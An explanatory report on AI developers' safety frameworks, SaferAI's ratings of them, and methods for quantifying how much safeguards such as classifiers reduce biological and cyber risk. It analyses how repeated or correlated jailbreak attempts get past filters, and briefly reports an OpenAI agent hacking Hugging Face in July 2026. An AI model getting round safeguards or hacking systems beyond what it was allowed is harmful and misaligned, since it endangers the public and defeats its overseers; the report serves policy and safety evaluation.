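# Do AI developers' safeguards reduce risk as much as claimed? SaferAI's critique and the industry's response

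## How developers came to rely on safeguards

A safeguard (or mitigation) is any measure meant to lower the risk from an AI model. Examples include filtering the model's answers, monitoring customers' accounts and protecting the files that hold the model itself. Since mid-2025, the leading AI developers have released models that they say might help someone build a biological weapon, and they cite their safeguards to defend the releases. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, replies that no developer has shown the remaining risk to be acceptable. The dispute centers on safety frameworks, a kind of document that hardly existed before 2023.

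### The if-then rule

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

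Most safety frameworks work by an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the framework names in advance, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold, which blocks release until the safeguards are ready, and a "Critical" one above it, which requires safeguards during development too. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Part of the rule's appeal is that developers have to do little until a model reaches a threshold. It also lets people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive agree on how to respond to them.

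Nearly all the frameworks cover the danger that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but their thresholds differ. Anthropic's threshold, in the version that METR quotes, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is met when a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

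Suppose a developer is training a model that might help novices build weapons. The developer can't hand the model to a few hundred novices with bad intentions to see what happens, so it uses a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable proxy for how much risk the model poses, such as its score on a test of laboratory know-how. If the score crosses a set threshold, the developer needs two kinds of safeguards. Deployment measures guard against misuse by people who have access to the model. A typical one is a classifier, a second program that reads the questions and answers and blocks those that bear on weapons. Containment measures are security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or from copying itself elsewhere. They matter because a thief who has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the classifier. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy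 for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of weapons questions that get past the classifier.

Some dangers get past both kinds of measure. A filter on customers does little if the model itself might deceive its developer or work against its instructions. The developer then needs an assurance process, which is work meant to give positive evidence that the model is safe, mainly with regard to loss of control.

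A risk model lists the steps that lead to harm (a novice decides to try, gets usable advice, obtains materials, makes the agent, releases it) and, where possible, gives each step a probability or a quantity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Risk tolerance is the most risk the developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. A hypothetical example is a chance of no more than one in 100,000 per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system's risk is acceptable.

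The frameworks attach a test, however rough, to the "if" half, but mostly describe the "then" half in qualitative terms. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's must bring it down to "acceptable levels". METR notes, though, that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely much more than the others on numerical benchmarks when they assess their models.

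*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes exceptions to this rule from three developers' frameworks, as they stood in August 2025. The exceptions let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor reaches the same threshold without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic justifies its exception by saying that its own contribution to the risk would by then be small. Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it may or may not adopt depending on what others do.

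### From "too weak to be dangerous" to "dangerous but protected"

For about the first year and a half, developers had to do little about biological risks under the if-then rule, because they reported that their models fell below the threshold. Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that a developer can argue that an AI system is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. The companies made the first argument until May 2025, and within about three months four of them had moved to the second.

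Anthropic went first, with Claude Opus 4 in May, and said the same of Opus 4.1 in August. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced only in August that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. In each case, Stein-Perlman reports, the company said that the model might give substantial help to extremists who wanted a biological weapon, though not to states. (Google DeepMind's statement also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and xAI's covered chemical ones.)

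Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their pre-release tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker than proving it, and a developer that adds safeguards on that basis is being cautious. But the earlier assurances may have been too confident. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies had never really shown that the previous generation of models, such as OpenAI's o3-pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked dangerous capabilities. By the summer of 2025, leading models were outscoring almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties.

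The change moved the burden of proof onto safeguards. While a model is too weak to help with dangerous work, it does not matter if a filter misses some requests. Once the model may be strong enough, the claim of safety depends entirely on how much the safeguards stop, and small differences in their performance make large differences in risk. If a filter blocks nine dangerous requests in ten, someone who rephrases the same request twenty times has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once, assuming each try is independent. If the filter blocks 999 in 1,000, the chance is 2 percent. One answer is not enough to make a weapon, and a developer that monitors accounts can stop the attempts early. But plenty of people would call either filter "robust", so a framework that requires only robustness does not distinguish between them.

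The developer must also stop extremists both from misusing the model through its own service and from getting the weights, because even a superb classifier can't stop someone who has a stolen copy. Stein-Perlman adds a route that the companies avoid discussing, in which a group more sophisticated than extremists could ever be steals the weights, then sells them, publishes them or stores them carelessly. The quality of the evidence for each protection varied considerably between companies.

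The new argument is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a released model can ask it biology questions and compare its scores with the developer's, but far fewer people can find out how often the classifier runs, what it misses, or who inside the company can access the model's weights. The public depends on developers to disclose this information, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

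### What the law asks about safeguards

The European Union and California now both have laws that bear on AI developers' safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and a provider may satisfy the Act by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties.

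Before releasing a model, the Code requires the provider to send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must describe every safeguard, its limits, and how it meets the requirement to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which covers users who try to trick the model and people who retrain it to remove its refusals. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which comes very close to measuring what the safeguards achieve. The provider has to leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or switches off safeguards.

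The Code requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative. Its examples include a score of "moderate" and a matrix entry of "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Risk tiers must be measurable, but a provider can define them by the model's capabilities alone. Each provider also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. As written, the Code could allow a company to meet the standard by reporting that its safeguards reduce a risk from "high" to "moderate" and justifying that in words.

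The AI Office does the checking, with some help from outsiders. Providers must give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for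 information* (Mätzler). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the questions covered cybersecurity and safety as well as copyright.

California's law, Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires such a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" matters that include applying safeguards, reviewing their adequacy before a release, and using third parties to assess their effectiveness. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

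The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but sets no comparable threshold for probability, so it defines a risk tolerance only in terms of severity. It also doesn't set a level of performance that safeguards must reach. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company within the revenue threshold. Because specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, developers have an incentive to promise "appropriate" protection rather than a specific level of it.

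Much depends on how California works out the details of its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, they list basic choices the state still has to make, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think California needs more people and organizations able to verify companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices will matter there too.

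SB 53, California's AI safety law, did badly in its first serious test. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the law did not cover the episode, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the incidents that must be reported under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November from the Governor of California, sets out recommendations that would go much further. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. For now, California law neither requires developers to submit to an audit nor sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release, according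 to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

### SaferAI's charge

SaferAI, founded by Siméon Campos, works on AI risk management. It rates developers' safety frameworks and builds risk models that try to quantify the harm an AI model could do. Campos also co-authored *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares companies' existing practices with a draft of the Code. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI was a chapter lead for the *International AI Safety Report*.

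SaferAI objects to the "then" half of the if-then rule. Developers say how capable a model must be before safeguards become necessary, but none states how well the safeguards must work or how much risk remains with them in place. SaferAI argues that without those two figures, a developer that calls its residual risk acceptable has not shown that it is.

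## What SaferAI's ratings found

### The first round

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. Chow (2024) reported in the TIME article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta and the French developer Mistral AI "very weak". xAI got 0 because, according to Campos, it had published barely anything about risk. A "strong" grade required a score above 4, according to SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. SaferAI's researchers judged the companies' procedures for finding flaws in their models, modeling threats and reducing risks, but did not test any models. Campos described the ratings as a stopgap until governments do such assessments.

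SaferAI soon cut Anthropic's grade to 1.9, saying the company had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions in version 2.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that version to 15 October 2024, two weeks after the ratings came out. In version 1, one threshold for stronger safeguards was a 50 percent success rate on a listed set of tasks, which tested for early signs that a model could copy itself and run on its own. In version 2, the threshold became the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to accelerate AI development dramatically (Anthropic put this at roughly a thousandfold scale-up within a year). An outsider can check a success rate on known tasks much more easily than whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

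SaferAI had the same complaint about safeguards. Anthropic had replaced specific measures with objectives, and promised to show that it had met them when the time came. SaferAI thought this amounted to asking the public for trust. Anthropic's own description, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, was of a "more flexible and nuanced approach", with a better process for judging whether safeguards are adequate. (This was the announcement of the new version, not a reply to SaferAI.)

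The criticism was partly fair, because an objective without a measurable target leaves the company free to decide afterwards whether it has succeeded. But Version 1 was less precise than SaferAI implied, since Anthropic suggested elsewhere in it that the listed tasks were only illustrative. An objective is also not necessarily a worse promise than a list of measures. SaferAI's later criteria reward companies for stating what their safeguards must achieve, whichever ones they install.

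### Twelve companies and 65 criteria

In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages and rated twelve companies. Anthropic got 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes a rival index, noted that SaferAI had found "weak to very weak" risk management at all twelve. Campos told Semafor that writing plans down at all was a big step for many of the companies, but that many were still far from what experts consider adequate.

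The full study followed in December 2025, with over 100,000 words explaining the scores. Its scores for these five companies differed from the July figures by two points at most. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

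The study uses 65 criteria, which SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't address it, 10 for a bare acknowledgment, 25 for a partial treatment, 50 for a moderate one with important gaps, 75 for a good one, 90 for an excellent one and 100 for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). SaferAI calls the standard aspirational, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that a company fell below a level others have reached.

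The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each area, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. A numerical target for misuse safeguards is central to SaferAI's complaint, but when the weights are multiplied, it is worth only about 0.9 percent of the total score, slightly more than the 0.8 percent for a strong "tone from the top" about risk.

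The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which company has the best case for its safeguards, and the scores on the relevant criteria are more useful. Anthropic ranks first largely because of governance, where it scored 49 percent. It scored only 10 percent for showing that its thresholds keep risk within its tolerance, and six lower-ranked companies did better on that criterion.

### The criteria on safeguards

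| What SaferAI looked for | Share of total score | Highest score | Companies at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk tolerance with severity and probability in numbers | 2.3% | 0% | 12 |
| A target for misuse safeguards, in words | 0.9% | 75% (OpenAI) | 0 |
| A target for misuse safeguards, in numbers | 0.9% | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 10 |
| Proof that misuse safeguards meet their target | 1.8% | 25% (six companies) | 3 |
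| Justification that paired thresholds keep risk below the tolerance | 3.3% | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 1 |

Some companies put numbers on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But neither says what probability of such an event it would accept. SaferAI's example of a complete risk tolerance is less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

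Developers mostly state their targets for misuse safeguards (deployment KCIs, in SaferAI's terms) in words rather than numbers. OpenAI scored highest because it distinguishes between resisting trickery, monitoring use, and restricting access to trusted customers. Meta, which aims to reduce risk to "moderate" levels but doesn't define "moderate", scored 10 percent.

Anthropic's target scored 50 percent, one of the better results. It covers ASL-3, the tier of protection that Anthropic applies to models that might help with weapons. It requires that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm", compared with other tools. Anthropic does not say what success rate counts as "consistently", how unlikely "highly unlikely" is, or how to measure a great increase in someone's ability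 to cause harm. If outside testers attacked the model for a week and got useful answers to 8 percent of their weapons questions, Anthropic could call this a pass under this wording because most of the attacks failed, and a critic could call it a failure because a patient attacker would eventually get what they needed.

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. SaferAI's example of a checkable target is that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. No company offers a comparable target. Even this one would need more detail, since stopping 99 percent of a novice's attempts is much easier than stopping 99 percent of an expert's.

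The scores for proof are low partly because SaferAI wants the proof in advance. It wants companies to set a target, such as 99.9 percent resistance to jailbreaks, and cite experiments showing that the planned measures can reach it. The six companies that scored 25 percent instead describe ways of collecting evidence later. Anthropic commits to stress-testing its safeguards, and Amazon and Microsoft commit to retesting their models with the safeguards on. OpenAI lists "potential" tests of effectiveness without promising to run them. SaferAI's standard is demanding, since a company may write its document before it has built the safeguards. SaferAI reasons that the rule should be predictable, and that a company that waits until a model is ready to launch before deciding what counts as proof will be under commercial pressure.

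The final criterion in the table connects the others. A company might say that if a model scores above some level on a biology test, its filter must block a given share of dangerous requests. It would then have to show that this combination keeps the risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind got 50 percent for explaining how its security levels relate to particular threats, though the explanation is mostly about theft of the model's weights. It got only 10 percent for defining a risk tolerance, even in words. The 50 percent looks generous, because a company can't show that a risk stays below a limit it hasn't set.

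Companies are more specific about security. Amazon scored 74 percent for its containment measures, which it describes over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. It checks some of these measures with formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified). The best score for deployment measures was 40 percent. SaferAI suggests that security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity practice, while people who build safeguards against misuse have less existing practice to draw on. Assurance processes, which address loss of control, scored lowest, with a median of 6 percent.

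SaferAI gives a company full marks for deployment measures if it has a strong enough process for independent verification, even if its own targets are vague and it proves little itself. No company has such a process. Only OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, describe any process for outsiders to verify these measures, and both make it optional. None of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

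### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI's 2025 ratings cover safety frameworks only. They leave out system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a particular model, as well as published research and internal practice. So when SaferAI reports "no proof" that safeguards meet their targets, it means no proof in the framework. A company could have tested its filter thoroughly and published the results in a system card without gaining a point. (What developers do publish there is a matter for a later section.)

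SaferAI argues that a framework commits a company to future actions, while a system card records what it did once. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from one company, and large companies publish more of everything. These are good reasons to focus on frameworks if the aim is to hold companies to their promises, as California's law does. They are weaker reasons if the aim is to judge whether a current model's safeguards reduce risk enough, because test results then matter more than promises.

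Google DeepMind made a similar objection in The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025), where a spokesperson said that SaferAI's report and the Future of Life Institute's did not take into account "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". Campos had already conceded part of this. He thought DeepMind did some good safety research and scored low because it made few solid commitments. DeepMind's comment did not address whether its safeguards have measurable targets anywhere else. The Guardian also approached OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but printed no replies. Chow's article on the first round contains no company comment either, and DeepMind appears to be the only rated company to have responded publicly.

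The change of scope also makes comparisons with 2024 unreliable, because SaferAI then counted everything a company had made public. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reports that Meta rose from 14 to 22 percent in a year, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in the first round. Their scores may have fallen partly because SaferAI stopped counting their research and system cards. The change of scope is less likely to explain Meta's rise, because Meta published a framework in February 2025 and gained under the narrower rules.

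Comparisons between scores made with the newer method are sounder. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost marks on some criteria. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. DeepMind first wrote that it "will" update its safety cases through further testing and revised threat models, then changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI acknowledges that a company can weaken its wording without weakening its practice, but neither company gave reasons clear enough for outsiders to tell whether its practice had weakened too.

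The scores are also too high because SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model never reaches it. It can also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a system card after promising to share its test results. Companies outside the leading five hold the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and SaferAI points out that a company may find it easier to make ambitious promises when it faces less pressure to carry them out.

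SaferAI prominently discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and it ranked the company third, with 24 percent. A framework written with the rater's help will include much of what the rater looks for, and G42 got 90 percent for its risk committee, its external audits and its security targets stated in words. The scores for misuse safeguards show no sign of favoritism, since G42 got zero there for both numerical targets and proof. Still, its third place is weak evidence that it manages risk better than Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

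Other raters place Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI's study gives Meta 21 percent and DeepMind 20, whereas Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gives DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute also ranked DeepMind above Meta in 2025. Both of these other raters count research and other evidence that SaferAI excludes. Even in SaferAI's study, DeepMind would have tied Meta if it had scored one step higher, 75 percent instead of 50, on the criterion about paired thresholds. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about such steps. Rankings also change quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

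Anthropic's score of 34 percent is out of date too. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the February revision the most significant yet.

### What companies could copy from each other

The peer ceiling of 54 percent is three times the median, which suggests that many companies could improve by adopting what their rivals already promise. This is most plausible in governance, where the median is 20 percent and the ceiling is 75 percent. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies could set up their own without inventing anything.

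A company that copied its rivals' best practices would score only 39 percent in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes risk tolerances and targets for safeguards. SaferAI suggests that the methods companies need in this area may not exist yet. On numerical targets for misuse safeguards, the same company would score 10 percent.

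## How a safeguard's effect could be given a number

SaferAI proposed a method for setting numerical targets in February 2025, ten months before it published the full ratings. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) starts from the amount of risk society will accept and works backward to how well the safeguards have to perform. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have set numerical safety goals for decades.

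### From a tolerance to a target

The developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues accept a described scenario with a numerical probability, such as an illustrative 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In principle, they want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to set their own, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

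The next step is a risk model, in which experts estimate how an AI system's abilities would change the probability of each step toward harm. For example, a developer could ask security experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A test built from such tasks would make a good KRI because a given score would have a known real-world meaning, unlike a score on an ordinary benchmark.

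The developer then sets KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs. Take an invented case in which the risk tolerance is a 0.01 percent chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. If a model would create a 1 percent chance per year when released without safeguards, the safeguards have to remove 99 percent of the risk. In general:

required reduction = 1 − (risk tolerance ÷ risk without safeguards)

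| Score on a biology test (KRI) | Risk per year without safeguards | Share of risk that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 60% | 1% | 99% |
| 80% | 5% | 99.8% |

The figures in the table are invented, but they show why one standard of "robust" safeguards can't work for every model. The tolerance stays fixed as models improve, so the safeguards have to improve too.

Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold) determine the third, so a developer can also start with the tolerance and what its safeguards can achieve, then calculate the KRI threshold. If its best safeguards remove 95 percent of the risk, it can release only models whose unprotected risk is 0.2 percent a year or less. Campos and colleagues think this is often the realistic approach, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can more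 easily limit how capable their models are. A developer that can't meet the required KCI threshold must halt development until it can.

Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget, which the developer divides among its model's capabilities and the risks that come with them. The budget has to cover theft as well as misuse. In the invented case, if the chance of an attack with a stolen copy is already 0.02 percent a year, the developer has exceeded the tolerance however good its filters are.

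Developers can do most of this work before the final training run, because only measuring key risk indicators (KRIs) and searching for unexpected dangers require the finished model.

### Why SaferAI wants numbers

A developer that releases a dangerous model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one. In the invented case, a company that releases the model with safeguards removing 95 percent of the risk accepts a 0.05 percent chance of an attack per year, five times its stated tolerance. If it had never stated a tolerance, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, would know it had accepted that much risk. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers now set their tolerance implicitly, through their choice of safeguards. The accepted risk can then rise with each new model without anyone deciding to raise it.

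*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that numerical claims are easier to prove wrong than vague ones. Almost any outcome fits a developer's claim that a model will not "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if the developer predicts a tenfold increase in damage and annual damage barely changes, reviewers can look for the mistake. Numbers also let people compare AI risks with each other and with risks in other industries, and they give regulators a limit to enforce. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

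These are good reasons to want numbers, but they aren't evidence that anyone can obtain them. The aviation authority has records of an enormous number of flights, and aircraft engineers know what each part is supposed to do.

### What safeguard tests would have to show

In the invented case, the developer might hope to reach 99 percent with two filters that each stop 90 percent of dangerous requests. This assumes for now that risk falls in proportion to the share of requests stopped. If the filters fail independently, the second stops 90 percent of what gets past the first, and only 1 percent of requests get through both. But two filters trained on similar examples may well miss similar requests. If the second stops just 10 percent of what gets past the first, 9 percent of requests get through both, so together the filters stop 91 percent. The residual risk is then 0.09 percent a year, nine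 times the tolerance.

The developer would not discover this by testing each filter separately. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the first filter might stop 900, and the second might stop 890 of those same requests plus 10 of the other 100. Each would score 90 percent on its own, but together they would stop only 91 percent. A KCI can measure the combined effect of several safeguards.

Suppose the developer does test the combination, with 300 independent attempts, and none gets through. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, 300 attempts with no failures would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049). The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

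This concerns only single requests, so it doesn't establish the 99 percent reduction that the developer needed. At a failure rate of 1 percent, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance to 1 percent, the safeguards could fail only about once in 10,000 tries. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. If account monitoring leads to a ban after five tries, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63 percent to 5 percent, unless the attacker can open another account.

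Real attackers' tries aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal, keeping what partly worked and dropping what didn't. A failure rate of 1 percent could mean that every phrasing of a request has a one-in-100 chance of getting through, or that one phrasing in 100 gets through every time. These are hard to tell apart with a random test. In the second case, an attacker who finds a phrasing that works can use it for every later question and post it online for others. Assuming independence can also overstate the danger, since someone who keeps sending slight variations of a blocked request probably has less than a 63 percent chance of getting through.

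The same problem affects the developer's tests. If its testers tried ten tricks in thirty variations each, the 300 attempts may be closer to ten independent tests. If the safeguard held in all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After release, attackers will also come up with tricks that no tester thought of.

A target for jailbreaks therefore also has to specify how much time and how many accounts attackers have, and someone has to estimate how much harm would result from a given chance of success.

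### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI's most detailed attempt to produce such estimates concerns hacking, where AI is already increasing the risk and the damage is comparatively easy to measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur diverting invoice payments with phishing emails to a leading state's top hacking unit stealing missile and aircraft designs. Each risk model estimates the expected economic damage per year.

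The team first estimated the damage without AI. One scenario involves gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of such gangs, the team started with an estimated 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. It assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40 percent of those attack companies of the right size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

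The team calculated the probability of a successful attack by dividing it into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hackers' tactics. A gang has a 60 percent chance of getting into the company's network, a 50 percent chance of running its malicious code once there, and so on. Since every stage has to succeed, the overall chance is 6.4 percent. At that rate, ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, and do about $0.8 million of damage per success, cause about $102 million of damage a year.

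The team then estimated how AI would change each of these figures. It used two benchmarks as KRIs. Cybench consists of problems from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked security experts, in effect, how many gangs there would be, or how likely a gang would be to get in, if an AI system could do a given task and all the easier ones. Nine experts answered these questions for the ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a group discussion in between. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range.

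Each expert made 50 such estimates per round, and the process took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the team instead had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The team also had the simulated experts make estimates for the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the human experts' estimates.

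Finally, the team connected the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which quantities depend on which. The benchmark results affect the number of attackers, the number of attempts they make, their chances of success at each stage and the damage they do, and these together determine the total. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values to get a total. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a spread of possible totals.

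In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all in the scenario of phishing by an amateur. The estimated damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools might hinder the attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The narrower ranges are a flaw in the estimates, so any decrease they caused is not evidence about how AI affects attackers.

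For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the simulated experts' estimates for the AI of the time ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year (5th to 95th percentile). For an AI system able to do even the hardest tasks the team had selected, they ranged from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. AI systems have become far better at hacking since October 2025, so the estimates for the stronger system are probably more relevant now.

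### The missing safeguards

None of the nine risk models includes the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they are using a modified model with public weights. They say one could account for safeguards by multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this factor out because even the leading AI models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which suggested that determined attackers could get most of what they wanted.

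That was a defensible assumption for a study of what AI could do for hackers. But SaferAI criticizes developers for not being able to say how much their safeguards reduce risk, and its own most detailed risk models don't estimate that reduction either. In the invented case, they would estimate only the 1 percent, not the 99 percent.

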